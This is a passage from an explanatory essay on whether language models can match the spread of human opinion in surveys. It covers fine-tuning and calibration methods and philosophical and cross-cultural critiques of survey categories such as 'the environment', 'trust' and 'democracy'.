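Liu and colleagues choose the weight $w$ so that the mixture stays close to the stated percentages but usually has the same top answer as the token probabilities. Over six models and three datasets, agreement on the top answer rose from 71.6 to 95.6 percent, and the total variation distance from people's answers rose from 28.8 to 33.8 percent. They call this a net gain because they weight both measures equally, but for anyone who wants to match a population, the match is five points worse. The mixture also doesn't change the model, so people who talk to it wouldn't get answers in those proportions. It is more useful as a check on rankings. For example, OLMo's match with Mongolia fell from second place to tenth when the mixture was used.

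Distributional pluralism depends on how the model answers. A model that always replies "agree" does not have it, even if it can correctly report that 55 percent of people agree. Meister and colleagues suggest working around this by asking the model for percentages and using an ordinary random sampler to choose an answer according to them. The combined system would be as pluralistic as the percentages are accurate, but someone would still have to supply the answer options for every question.

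### Whether alignment training narrows the answers

Sorensen and colleagues suggested in 2024 that assistant training narrows a model's answers, based on their own initial experiments and earlier work. A simplified case shows how the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, could have this effect. Suppose that 60 percent of raters agree with a statement, 40 percent disagree, and each rewards a reply that shares their view. A model that always agrees is rewarded 60 percent of the time, while one that agrees in 60 percent of runs is rewarded only 52 percent of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), so training favours giving the same answer every time.

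Those experiments concerned models from 2024 or earlier, but later models show the same narrowness. Across the six models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the token probabilities had an average normalised entropy of 0.32, compared with 0.75 for people. The models differed a great deal, and GPT-4.1 was much further from the human figure than DeepSeek.

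This is weaker evidence about the cause. All six models had already been trained as assistants, and only comparing the same model before and after that training could show how much of the narrowness it produces. The stated percentages also complicate the explanation because they were, if anything, too evenly spread, which suggests that these models can still represent disagreement but do not answer in proportion to it.

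### Fine-tuning on survey shares

The most direct remedy is to continue training the model on survey results. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this with their SubPOP dataset. They started with models that had not been trained as assistants, because earlier work had found such models better at predicting survey answers.

Each training example combines a description of a group, a question with lettered options, and the shares of the group that chose each option. One example names people who live in the southern United States. The question is how likely it is that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man, and the options run from "very likely" to "very unlikely", with "refused" as a fifth. The model produces a probability for each letter, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the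 loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,g}\left[\sum_o p_H(o \mid q,g)\,\log\frac{p_H(o \mid q,g)}{p_\theta(o \mid q,g)}\right].$$

Here $p_H$ is the share of group $g$ that chose option $o$ on question $q$, $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for that option, and the average is over all pairs of question and group. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose. If a group splits evenly between two options, a model that gives them 60 and 40 percent has a loss of 0.02 (with natural logarithms), while one that gives them 90 and 10 percent has a loss of 0.51.

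Minimizing the divergence is nearly the same objective as in the first stage of a model's training, which minimizes cross-entropy. The two measures differ only by a quantity that depends on the human answers, so training can't change it. Here, though, the answer frequencies come from weighted samples of named groups.

The training data come from 3,229 questions in Pew's American Trends Panel, answered by 22 groups of Americans defined by traits such as region, education and ideology. This gives about 70,000 pairs, each matching a group with its distribution of answers to one question. Suh and colleagues kept two other sets of questions for testing, OpinionQA, which has about 500 questions from other waves of the same panel, and a set of 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which NORC at the University of Chicago runs.

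The researchers measured error by the Wasserstein distance, so lower figures are better. For their largest model, Llama-3-70B, fine-tuning reduced the error from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 on OpinionQA, and from 0.160 to 0.096 on the General Social Survey. Dividing the answers evenly among the options would have given errors of 0.178 and 0.208, respectively. To estimate sampling noise, the researchers also compared random subsamples of the human respondents with the full sample. This gave errors of about 0.03, roughly a third of the fine-tuned model's error.

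The paper reports a 32 to 46 percent improvement over the best alternative. The improvement calculated from its results table is somewhat lower, at 32 to 40 percent for OpinionQA and 34 to 42 percent for the General Social Survey.

Fine-tuning also helped with groups that were absent from the training data. SubPOP's training set has no age groups, but fine-tuning a small Llama model on it removed an average of 44.7 percent of the avoidable error (the error beyond sampling noise) for four age groups. The average was 46.7 percent for the 22 groups in the training data.

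These gains could have come just from more human-looking answers in general, so Suh and colleagues tested whether the model responded to the group's name. Among real people, the further apart two groups are in education, the more their answers differ. The model showed no such pattern before fine-tuning when they changed the education level in the prompt, but it did afterward, even though it had trained on only two of the six levels. This is good evidence that it had learned something about how groups differ.

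More data would probably help, but with diminishing returns. A random quarter of the training set gave 72 to 78 percent of the full improvement. By extending the trend, the researchers estimate that 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions for the same 22 groups, would bring Mistral-7B from 0.096 to 0.07.

### Correcting the percentages afterwards

Supervised calibration corrects a model's output without changing the model. Kambhatla and colleagues get a distribution of answers from the model, then use a regression to turn each option's share into a better estimate of the human share. In their example, a model divides its answers about trust in doctors and nurses as 60, 20, 20 and 0 percent, while people divide as 25, 50, 10 and 15 percent. The regression receives these as four separate pairs of model and human shares (60 and 25, 20 and 50, 20 and 10, 0 and 15). The researchers then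 rescale the corrected shares to add up to 100 percent.

Calibration by regression needs only the model's output and some questions whose survey answers are known, so it works with commercial models that only their developers can retrain. The tests used a separate regression for each combination of 15 models, three surveys, three ways of getting a distribution and two kinds of prompt. Calibration improved the match in 94.8 percent of these settings. The average gain on the OpinionQA score was 16.3 points out of 100, and one to ten example distributions were usually enough.

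The regression behind these gains mostly learns how far to spread the model's answers, which may be why a handful of examples is enough. It can't correct for the model underrating one particular answer, because its only input is the model's percentage. It must therefore give the two pairs that start from 20 percent the same corrected value, even though their targets differ.

One set of results suggests that the correction sometimes discards the model's answers entirely. Before calibration, Claude, Llama and Mistral scored 77.1, 66.0 and 74.3 in matching people with high incomes on the World Values Survey. Afterwards, all three scored 82.2. They also tied at 80.2 for middle incomes and 82.4 for low incomes. The regressions were most likely returning the same distribution for all three models, whatever percentages the models produced.

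Calibration also made the match scores of different groups more similar. On a survey about science and health, the average match across five models rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa and fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand. That may be fair if the aim is similar accuracy everywhere, but it makes the models less accurate for some populations.

### Learning the differences between groups

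When researchers already have some answers to a question, a fine-tuned model is useful only if it estimates the population better than those answers do. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, point out that earlier work often omitted this comparison. They took samples of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents from five large surveys and treated the full surveys as the truth.

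The raw samples had an average Wasserstein error of 0.135. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had an error six times as large, 0.808, when the researchers simply asked it. Fine-tuning it on the samples with SubPOP's method reduced the error to 0.121, only slightly better than the samples themselves. The same method gave Llama3-8B an error of 0.139, which is worse than using the raw samples without a model.

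Distribution Shift Alignment is meant to make better use of the sample by training a model on how answers change from one group to another. Huang and colleagues reason that a model may not be able to predict how many people like sports cars but may well predict that younger people like them more. The first of the method's two stages fine-tunes the model on the answer shares of narrow groups, each defined by several traits at once. Many of these groups contain only a few respondents, so their shares are unreliable.

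The second stage takes pairs of groups that differ in one trait, such as living in a city or a village, and measures the shift between their answers at the same percentiles. If the top tenth of city dwellers give a score of at least 8 and the top tenth of villagers at least 6, the shift at that point is 2. The method estimates the shift from all the pairs that differ in this trait and applies it to the larger group's distribution. It then trains the model to give the result for the smaller group, so that predictions for small groups also draw on data from large ones.

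With this second stage, Qwen3-4B's error fell to 0.106. The method gave a better estimate than the raw sample for 94 to 99 percent of the groups, compared with 48 to 63 percent for SubPOP's method. Huang and colleagues calculate that the two-stage method needs 53 to 69 percent less survey data to reach a given accuracy. The gains were marginal when the sample was large.

The reasoning behind the method assumes that changing one trait shifts answers in the same way whatever a person's other traits are. For example, moving to a city would have to shift the answers of young and old people, or of religious and secular people, in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that real traits are correlated and that this could make the estimates less accurate, but the method still worked in their tests.

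Calibration and Distribution Shift Alignment solve different problems. Calibration mainly corrects an unrealistic spread of answers, and it takes little compute and needs only a few known distributions. Distribution Shift Alignment can improve on the survey data it starts from, but it requires access to the model's weights and data from hundreds or thousands of individual respondents with known backgrounds.

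### Unseen questions and unfamiliar populations

Sorensen and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers could train models on survey data, but thought it unclear how well the results would carry over to new questions. Several tests have now given fairly encouraging results for questions in a familiar format. For example, SubPOP's gains carried over from Pew's questions to those of another American survey organisation.

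In a more international study, Huang and colleagues trained models on World Values Survey answers from 46 countries, then tested them on new questions, on eight African countries outside the training data, and on both at once. For Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning by SubPOP's method reduced the Wasserstein error from 0.088 to 0.062 on the new questions, from 0.105 to 0.067 on the new countries, and from 0.101 to 0.073 on both. Adding the second stage of Distribution Shift Alignment reduced these errors further, to 0.051, 0.062 and 0.069. The second stage helped least with the new countries. The researchers explain that it teaches the model how groups differ within the training countries, and those differences may not hold elsewhere.

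*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) studied how far the training's effects extend beyond its subject. Its results are preliminary because it is a workshop paper that used a single small model. Fine-tuning on 70 percent of OpinionQA reduced the average Wasserstein error from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Raising the temperature by the same amount for every question reduced it to 0.17. So about half of the improvement could be achieved by flattening the probabilities, without learning anything about particular opinions.

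This makes the paper's results on new topics harder to interpret. Jo trained the model on one subject at a time, such as religion, gender or the environment, and tested it on the others. The match improved in almost every case. The largest gains were from COVID-19 and politics to trust in institutions, and from technology companies to the culture surrounding technology. Jo attributes the transfer to connections between the topics. Such connections could explain why some pairs of topics gained more than others, but a flatter distribution alone could produce a modest gain on nearly all of them.

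The paper also includes a rare test without a list of options. It uses questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which 100 people answer in their own words. Asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. The model generated 100 answers to each question, and software grouped those with similar meanings. Before training, for about 30 percent of the questions, none of the model's answers matched any human answer. Training on a tenth of the data reduced this share to 20 percent on new questions. The average total variation distance was still 0.67, although the questions were about everyday American life and far easier than most questions about values.

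Fine-tuning also affected unrelated abilities. After training on OpinionQA, the model did worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After training on *Family Feud*, it did better on that test but left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines. Jo has guessed at the reasons but not tested them. The harm might be smaller in larger models.

### What a perfect match would establish

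A model that matched every group on every question, including questions and countries it had never seen, would predict how each group fills in a questionnaire. Such predictions are enough for the uses Suh and colleagues have in mind, which are pilot tests and deciding which groups a survey should sample more heavily. Huang and colleagues want only to estimate what a larger survey with the same questionnaire would have found, and they explicitly do not claim to recover people's preferences "in an absolute sense".

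The training objective has the same limit. SubPOP supplies the answer options with each question, and the loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to their letters. If a group finds none of the options apt and most of its members settle for B, the model scores perfectly by predicting B. What they would rather have said doesn't affect the score. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers can flatten opinions, and that models express different views when they write freely. They kept to fixed options because longer answers are hard to score and models often refuse to give them.

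None of these experiments tests whether a model can represent a group's outlook in the group's own terms. To test that, researchers would have to let the model choose the terms, perhaps by having it explain the group's position and asking members whether they recognise it as theirs. Even in the *Family Feud* test, the questions came from a game show, and the model's answers counted only if they matched ones on the show's list.

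## What a shared question assumes about the people who answer it

In the World Values Survey, respondents choose which of two statements about the environment and economic growth "comes closer to your own point of view". The first gives priority to protecting the environment, "even if it causes slower economic growth and some loss of jobs". The second gives priority to growth and jobs, "even if the environment suffers to some extent". The wording appears in QoG's *Protecting environment vs economic growth (%)*, an entry in a University of Gothenburg data catalogue. In Chile in 2018, 53.8 percent of respondents chose the environment and 39.1 percent chose growth. In Egypt, 31.7 percent chose the environment and 54.8 percent chose growth.

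In parts of the southern Andes in Peru and Bolivia, people treat certain mountains as beings that watch over herds and fields, expect offerings and punish neglect. Suppose a villager there opposes a mine planned for one of these mountains because she expects the mountain to take revenge. If an interviewer puts this item to her, she may well choose the environment. A conservationist in Lima who wants to save a rare frog would choose it too, and the survey would count the two as agreeing.

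Her neighbour also makes offerings to the mountain, but he needs work and chooses growth. He doesn't think this is disloyal to the mountain, because miners can make offerings too. Bolivian miners have long made them to the Tío, a being they regard as the owner of the ore. He may never think of the mountain as part of "the environment".

If we read these answers as opinions about the environment, we assume that the mountain is part of the environment, that harm to it comes in degrees, and that people are entitled to weigh this harm against jobs. Several thinkers have objected to such assumptions. Some claim only that the question may not interest the villager, while others claim that she lives in a different world.

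### Questions that people have not asked themselves

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu criticised polling in a January 1972 lecture, published as *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973). He objected to three assumptions pollsters make: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have the same value, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. Pollsters make the third assumption by putting the same question to everybody. Bourdieu had little quarrel with their sampling, and he thought polls could be useful to social science if researchers took certain precautions.

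His argument against this last assumption starts with the people who commission polls. Polling institutes ask the questions that somebody will pay to have answered, and in his account these mostly reflect the concerns of people in power. He and his colleagues searched the files of French research institutes for questions about education. They found more than 200 asked since the student revolt of May 1968, and fewer than 20 asked between 1960 and 1963. The institutes had often asked whether politics should enter secondary schools, but very rarely whether the curriculum or the teaching should change.

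People who have never considered a question usually answer it anyway. According to Bourdieu, they do so by turning it into one they have a view on. For example, people lower in the social hierarchy tend to see the punishment of children as a moral matter, while the upper classes may see it as political. A poll that reports all their answers as positions on policy combines answers to two different questions. He compares this to adding measurements in centimetres to measurements in kilometres.

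This can give a false picture of a whole class. Political sociologists had concluded from surveys in many countries that working-class people were more authoritarian than others. Bourdieu replies that the pattern depends on which questions are asked. As social position rises, support for a "non-repressive education" rises, but support for teachers' right to strike when their jobs are threatened falls. He therefore calls the claim that the working class is repressive neither true nor false, because it holds for relations between parents and children or between the sexes, but not for changes to the social order.

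He also treats missing answers as evidence about the question. In the surveys he examined, women failed to answer more often than men, and the gap widened as the questions became more political. Education mattered most where a question required knowledge, and on moral questions the classes differed little. A group's result therefore has two parts, its chance of having an opinion and its chance of being in favour once it has one:

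$$P(\text{yes}) = P(\text{opinion}) \times P(\text{yes} \mid \text{opinion}).$$

In Bourdieu's example, 20 percent of people support a government, 50 percent oppose it and 30 percent don't reply. The 20 percent is the product of two factors, the share of people who reply (0.7) and the share of those who reply that support the government (about 0.29). A survey target that leaves out the missing answers keeps only the second factor.

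On the environment item, 11.4 percent of Egyptians and 3.9 percent of Chileans said they did not know. In the World Values Survey's master questionnaire, interviewers are instructed not to read "don't know" aloud, so these people had to volunteer it. The trade-off in the question may be less familiar in Egypt, though national totals can't confirm this.

The villager has probably never had to choose between the environment and economic growth in general, as ministers and party programmes do. She has to decide whether she wants this mine to open on this mountain, and she will probably answer the survey as if it had asked about that.

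Bourdieu gives few figures for his claims about missing answers, and all his own evidence is French. The Russian sociologist Vyalykh (2021), in *And Yet It Does Exist!*, disputes Bourdieu's charge that polls are tendentious, artificial and politically partisan. But the argument about unfamiliar questions is hard to dismiss, because it applies even to people who share a language, a school system and a government. The remedy, asking more questions, is also fairly ordinary. Bourdieu thought a good questionnaire would need at least sixty questions to capture what lay behind people's views of a single education minister.

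### Meanings that belong to practices

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor begins with a familiar objection to surveys of people's values. To write the questionnaire, researchers must already have some understanding of those values, and anyone who disputes that understanding can dispute what the results mean. Political scientists answer that, whatever inspired the questionnaire's statements, it is a checkable fact that politically active people agree with them more often than others do. Taylor then asks what such findings leave out even when they are correct.

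Taylor's main example is negotiation. In a society like his own, people distinguish between entering negotiations and breaking them off, and between bargaining in good and bad faith. These distinctions make sense only among parties who see themselves as separate and free to refuse. Drawing on a historian's account, he describes the traditional Japanese village, where people placed a high value on unanimous decisions. They discussed their differences and adjusted to one another, but the consensus would have broken down if two organised parties had each pressed for the best terms. A translator who called these discussions "bargaining" would misdescribe them.

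For Taylor, bargaining, like voting or chess, exists only where people draw the distinctions that define it. Pushing pieces of wood around a board isn't chess without the rules. He contrasts this with astronomy, where two peoples with different theories of the heavens still live under the same heavens. He calls the shared distinctions that define a practice intersubjective meanings. They aren't personal opinions that people bring to a negotiation, so a survey of personal opinions can't record them. Such a survey assumes that people share the practice and records how they differ within it.

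People can share these meanings and still disagree fiercely. Taylor argues that the Reformation and the American Civil War were so bitter partly because each side fully understood the other. The spread of answers to a question is therefore a poor guide to whether people share its categories. Respondents may understand each other perfectly and still split evenly, and a large majority may include people who mean quite different things by the same answer.

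Making an offering to a mountain is also a practice in Taylor's sense. Someone who burns coca leaves and llama fat on a hillside is making an offering only if people understand the mountain as a recipient. If the villager says the environment should come first, she may be sincere, but the survey has turned an obligation to the mountain into an attitude towards nature. The item even has the form of a bargain, trading some damage for some jobs. Taylor accused the political scientists of his day of treating politics everywhere as the processing of competing demands, an idea he traced to their own societies' bargaining culture.

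An interpretation like this is hard to check. Taylor admits that it rests on other interpretations, and that if someone rejects those, "there is nowhere else the argument can go". He calls his picture of the Japanese village simplified, and another historian might find factions and hard bargaining there. Survey researchers can at least repeat each other's measurements. Taylor's argument gives good reason to suspect that a survey item leaves something out, but it doesn't provide a way to identify which items do.

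### Kinds that cut across each other

Thomas Kuhn's early work suggested to many readers that scientists on either side of a revolution could barely communicate. In later papers, beginning with *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he defended a narrower idea called local incommensurability. Most words keep their meaning when a theory changes, and the difficulty communicating comes from small groups of words for kinds of things. People learn the words in each group together, by contrasting one kind with another.

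For example, followers of Ptolemy used the word "planet" for the bodies that wander among the fixed stars, including the Sun, the Moon and Mars but not the Earth. Followers of Copernicus used it for bodies that travel around the Sun, including the Earth and Mars but not the Sun. The two kinds overlap, but neither contains the other. Kuhn argued that one vocabulary cannot include both, because people who use each word expect its members to behave in certain ways, and those expectations conflict. To use the other side's word, astronomers therefore have to learn the other system and remember which one they are using.

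The survey item puts the villager's mountain on the side of the environment, along with a gravel bank and the frog. For the villagers, the important division may be between those they owe something and things they may freely use. The mountain would then belong with the neighbours, and the gravel with the tools. Both "the environment" and "those we owe something" include the mountain, but neither category contains the other. We therefore can't use the share of people who put the environment first to work out how many people would sell the gravel but never the mountain.

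The villager and the conservationist can still agree on what a job is, what the mine would pay and whether the stream has turned brown. If Kuhn is right, we should expect trouble with particular questions but not with a whole questionnaire.

### From different views to different worlds

Some anthropologists make the stronger claim that groups can differ in their ontology, meaning what they take to exist and how they divide the world into kinds of things, and that calling this a difference in belief already takes one side. Books in this line of work include *A World of Many Worlds* (2018), edited by Marisol de la Cadena and Mario Blaser, and Arturo Escobar's *Designs for the Pluriverse* (2018). The pluriverse is a reality that consists of many worlds. *Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) draws on this work and explains a related proposal by the anthropologist Annemarie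 Mol, that there are different realities instead of one reality that people see from different perspectives.

In her 2010 article *Indigenous Cosmopolitics in the Andes*, de la Cadena describes a 2006 protest in Cusco, Peru, against a planned mine near the mountain Ausangate. She took part because she thought the mine would ruin the pastures that people depended on. Her friend Nazario Turpo, a villager and ritual specialist, agreed, but he also feared Ausangate itself, which he said would not allow the mine and might kill people in its anger.

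Both of them could have chosen the environment on the World Values Survey item. A defender of surveys might reply that pollsters could easily record the difference by adding an item about whether mountains can become angry. Turpo would agree with it, while most people in Lima would not. In the anthropologists' view, this turns the mountain's anger into a fact about Turpo's mind. Officials can then respect his belief as part of his culture while deciding about the mine as if only rock were at stake.

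That is a serious political objection, but it doesn't show there are many worlds. The fieldwork shows that people make offerings to the mountain and give its anger as a reason for acting. Someone who believes in a single world can accept all this and still think either Turpo or the geologists are wrong about the mountain.

The added item would also largely solve the survey researcher's problem, and a model could learn to match the answers. But whoever wrote the questionnaire would first have to know that the item was needed, and they could not have learned this from the answers to the original question.

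### Looking for assumed categories in language models

Haghighi and colleagues apply these ideas to AI. They argue that research on bias has mostly been about values, such as whether a model's output is fair to a group, and has neglected ontologies, or "what we allow ourselves to think or talk about". If a model always draws trees in the same few countries, that is a question of values in this sense. The ontological question is what counts as a tree, such as whether it ends at the ground or includes the roots and fungi that connect it to other trees.

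Haghighi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree in four ways: with no context, after saying "I'm from Iran", in Persian, and after stating that everything is connected. Even when the prompt referred to Iran, they found the results "eerily similar", with symmetrical branches on an isolated trunk and no visible roots. But a handful of pictures can't show how often a model draws roots. Artists also commonly leave out roots because roots are underground, so someone who believed that all trees are connected might draw the same picture.

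In a separate test, the researchers put 14 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard. When asked what a human is, all four chatbots described a biological individual, and none described humans as interconnected with other beings. The researchers also asked what views of reality a person might form after memorising all of a model's training text, and no chatbot named a non-Western philosophy.

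The chatbots could name such philosophies when asked for them in the next question. Bard mentioned Taoism and the Maori concept of whakapapa. GPT-3.5 listed "African ontologies" as a single item, and GPT-4 put all Indigenous ontologies into one category. The chatbots seldom grouped Western schools this way. Haghighi and colleagues conclude that the training data contain varied ontologies that remain relatively hidden in the output, so adding more varied data may not be enough.

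The test can't prove much, because the researchers asked each chatbot each question only once. Suppose each of the four chatbots would name a non-Western philosophy in half its runs. If their answers were independent, the chance that none did so in one run each would be about 6 percent. If they would do so in a fifth of their runs, the chance would be 41 percent. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the chatbots didn't usually name a non-Western philosophy, but weak evidence that they rarely did. The four were also not fully independent, since GPT-4 and Copilot used the same underlying model.

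Haghighi and colleagues also developed their questions in conversation with GPT-3.5, one of the systems they then tested. They did not compare the chatbots' answers with those of people, many of whom would also call a human a biological individual. The chatbots are now several generations old. The researchers describe the exercise as a kind of thought experiment, not an exhaustive evaluation.

Their analysis of Generative Agents rests on firmer evidence, because they could read the program's code. Generative Agents uses a language model to simulate 25 characters in a virtual environment. The program retrieves a character's memories based on their relevance, recency and importance. The model rates importance, and the designers give breakfast as an example of a low score and a breakup as a high one. Only events during waking hours receive a score, so the characters' dreams never count, although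 dreams are important in many cultures. A designer could give the characters different values and still leave their dreams unscored.

Haghighi and colleagues see a similar limit in training on human ratings, where people usually choose between existing responses. Fine-tuning a model on the share of survey respondents who chose each answer has the same limit.

### People do answer, and some speak both languages

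Perhaps the simplest reply to these critics is that people can answer such questions without much difficulty. In Peru, 1,369 of 1,501 respondents gave a valid answer to the environment item in 2001 (IHSN, *World Values Survey 2001, Wave 4*, 2021), and 1,403 of 1,500 did in 2006 (IHSN, *World Values Survey 2006, Wave 5*, 2021). If the item had made no sense to many Peruvians, we would expect more missing answers. The item asks only which statement comes closer to a person's view, so neither has to fit exactly. People can also give a different answer, as 2.6 percent of Chileans did in 2018.

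These figures are good evidence that the item doesn't confuse Peruvians in general, but weak evidence about the villager. If Bourdieu is right, people will answer unfamiliar questions, so a high response rate can't count against his argument. National samples also contain few people like her. Of the 1,400 Peruvians whom the World Values Survey interviewed in 2018, 66 spoke Quechua at home and 12 spoke Aymara. Only some of these 78 would regard a mountain as she does, though some Spanish speakers might too.

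A model could be completely wrong about this group and its score would hardly change. If the country were evenly divided and all 78 switched from one statement to the other, the national shares would change by less than six percentage points. A model that still matched the old shares would have a similarity of about 0.95 on the GlobalOpinionQA measure.

Another reply is that bilingual people move between these outlooks every day, so the outlooks can't be so different. IHSN lists a Spanish questionnaire but no Quechua one for the 2018 survey in Peru, so many Quechua speakers probably answered in Spanish. Turpo could discuss both the pastures and the mountain's anger, and de la Cadena understood him.

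Kuhn responds that learning a second language is different from translating it into the first. A historian can learn to use "planet" as Ptolemy did without finding a modern word that covers the same bodies. Taylor makes a related point about children in missionary schools, who learn another society's ideas as abstract ideals because the practices that support them are missing. Bilinguals show that people can learn another culture's categories and explain them, so they could tell a pollster what the environment item leaves out. Their ability to do this is a strong objection to the idea that cultures are closed to each other, but it doesn't show that a careful translation of the item would solve the problem.

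The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of wholly different conceptual schemes makes sense, because we can recognise something as a language only if we can translate much of it and find that its speakers share many of our beliefs. He added that when translation fails only in part, no clear line separates differences in concepts from differences in opinions. We might therefore never settle whether the villager has a different concept of a mountain or unusual beliefs about one. This may not matter to a pollster, since the villager's choice between the two statements reveals neither her concept of a mountain nor her beliefs about one.

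### Disagreement within the village

Critics of the pluriverse claim also object that saying a people has an ontology suggests that its members share one. But an Andean village may include evangelical Protestants who refuse to make offerings, young people who have worked in the mines, and people who make offerings mainly because their parents did. Replacing Peru's national survey distribution with "the Andean view" would conceal these differences, just as national figures conceal differences between regions.

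The anthropologist David Graeber made a version of this objection in 2015, in *Radical Alterity Is Just Another Way of Saying "Reality"*. He had done fieldwork in Madagascar, where people disagreed about charms and unseen powers and were often unsure how they worked. He argued that an anthropologist who treats their statements as descriptions of a separate reality cannot easily allow for their doubts or for the possibility that they are mistaken. The Métis anthropologist Zoe Todd criticised the same movement in 2016 for neglecting Indigenous thinkers who had long written about these matters.

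Haghighi and colleagues take such criticisms seriously and warn that broad labels such as "indigenous ontology" can turn living people into a myth about a distant other. They found this kind of caricature in the chatbots' answers. If a model's answers referred to vengeful mountains whenever someone mentioned Quechua, they would contain the same mistake as an earlier model's answers about Russians and traditional values.

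The objection weakens any claim about what Andean people think as a group. It barely affects the original example, which needs only one villager who opposes the mine for the mountain's sake and one conservationist who opposes it for the frog's. It may even strengthen the case for caution, because if people in a single village rely on different categories, researchers can't fix the problem by writing one questionnaire for Lima and another for the Andes.

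### The claim that survives

Kuhn's local version holds up best against these replies. On some items, the options cut across distinctions that matter to some respondents. Those people can still answer, and can often explain in either language why the options don't quite fit, but the count of their choices doesn't show what they think. Bourdieu's point about unfamiliar questions also holds, even where everyone shares the same categories. Neither claim assumes that people live in separate worlds or that everyone in a culture thinks alike.

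Survey researchers can also test the modest version. An item on whether someone has a paid job will probably mean much the same to the villager and the conservationist. The item on the environment and growth may work well for most people in Lima but badly for some people in a valley with a proposed mine. Philosophers can't work out from examples how many items have this problem, or how many people those items misrepresent.

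## Survey words that change meaning between countries

Researchers have shown that a few common survey words vary in meaning between countries. Trust, democracy and religion are among the most important, and each causes a different problem for anyone using survey answers as a target for AI models.

### Trust in "most people"

The standard survey question about trust is, "Generally speaking, would you say that most people can be trusted ..." For *30% of adults say most people can be trusted*, the polling company Ipsos put a version of it to adults under 75 in 30 countries. On average, 30 percent said that most people can be trusted. The share was highest in China and India, at 56 percent, and below 15 percent in Brazil, Malaysia and Turkey.

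Researchers usually want this question to measure trust in strangers. Newton and Zmerli explain in *Three forms of trust and their association* that many writers think this kind of trust matters most in a large and mobile society, where people constantly deal with strangers. But a respondent may think of people they know instead. In a British study published in 2010, Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith asked people whom they had thought of while answering. Those who had thought of people they knew were more likely to say that most people can be trusted.

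In *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (2011), Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel estimated how wide a circle of people respondents in 51 countries had in mind when asked about trusting "most people". They called this width the radius of trust. Delhey explained in The Local's *Survey* (2011) that earlier rankings had relied on this one question, although people in different countries differed in whom they counted as "most people".

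The researchers used a wave of the World Values Survey that also asked how much people trusted six particular groups. Three were in-groups (family, neighbours and people the respondent knows personally), and three were out-groups (people met for the first time, people of another religion and people of another nationality). Within each country, the researchers estimated how well the two kinds of trust predicted a person's answer to the standard question. In simplified form, the model is

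$$T_i = a + b_{\text{in}} I_i + b_{\text{out}} O_i + e_i.$$

Here $T_i$ is person $i$'s answer to the standard question, $I_i$ and $O_i$ are the person's trust in in-groups and out-groups, and $e_i$ is the part of the answer that these two don't explain. If $b_{\text{out}}$ is large, people who say that most people can be trusted also tend to trust strangers, so they probably had strangers in mind. The radius is $b_{\text{out}} - b_{\text{in}}$.

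In 41 of the 51 countries, trust in out-groups was the better predictor. This is fairly good for the standard question, since it suggests that in most places "most people" mainly refers to strangers. But the radius was much narrower in some countries, especially in East Asia.

The researchers corrected the ranking by multiplying each country's level of trust by a weight based on its radius. Suppose that 50 percent of people in one country say that most people can be trusted, and the country's weight is 0.4. Its adjusted score is 20. A second country with 35 percent and a weight of 0.8 scores 28 and moves ahead. In the real ranking, South Korea fell 18 places and Thailand 17, according to Marginal Revolution's *How far does the radius of trust extend?* (2014). China and Romania also fell a long way, while Argentina, Poland and Slovenia gained the most.

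One weakness of the correction is that it infers what people meant from a correlation, without asking them. Another is that it needs variation in how much people trust their in-groups. In a study of 76 countries, *Generalizing Trust* found that high in-group trust is the norm, and if nearly everyone in a country trusts their family, little variation remains for estimating $b_{\text{in}}$. The correction also assigns one radius to a whole country, although people within it surely differ. *Revisiting the “Trust Radius” Question* proposes a measure for individuals and reports that it has better predictive validity than either the standard question or an earlier measure of radius.

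The differences between countries seem to be systematic. With data on up to 44,845 people in 36 countries, *Individualist–Collectivist Culture and Trust Radius* found that the trust radius tends to be narrower in collectivist cultures, where people's ties to their own groups matter more. The standard question therefore probably overstates trust in strangers in the same countries each time, so larger samples won't remove the error.

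A simpler remedy is to split the question, as the World Values Survey does by asking about the six groups separately. "People you meet for the first time" leaves much less room for interpretation than "most people".

### What people rate when they rate their democracy

The World Values Survey asks "how democratically is this country being governed today", on a scale from 1 ("not at all democratic") to 10 ("completely democratic"). People in authoritarian countries often rate their governments well on questions like this. In the 2022 Democracy Perception Index, an international poll, 83 percent of Chinese respondents described their country as democratic, compared with 49 percent of Americans.

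If democracy requires elections that the government can lose, these answers put the two countries in the wrong order. Chinese respondents may be afraid to criticise the government, may apply a lower standard than Americans do, or may mean something else by "democracy".

Jie Lu and Tianjian Shi argued in *The Battle of Ideas and Discourses Before Democratic Transition* (2015) that "democracy" can have a different meaning in China. In their account, the Communist Party promotes an idea of democracy as guardianship, in which capable leaders listen to the people and govern in their interest. Someone who understands democracy this way can sincerely call China democratic while knowing that nobody can vote the party out.

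In *Democracy in Translation* (1998), the American political scientist Frederic Schaffer describes a different shift in Senegal. He found that many speakers of Wolof, the country's most widely spoken language, used *demokaraasi*, a word borrowed from French, to mean consensus, solidarity and even-handed treatment. This was especially true of those with little French schooling. Villagers who agree to vote for the same candidate to avoid falling out might see this as *demokaraasi*, while a political scientist might worry about the lack of competition. Translating "democracy" as *demokaraasi*, the obvious choice, therefore changes the meaning of a survey question.

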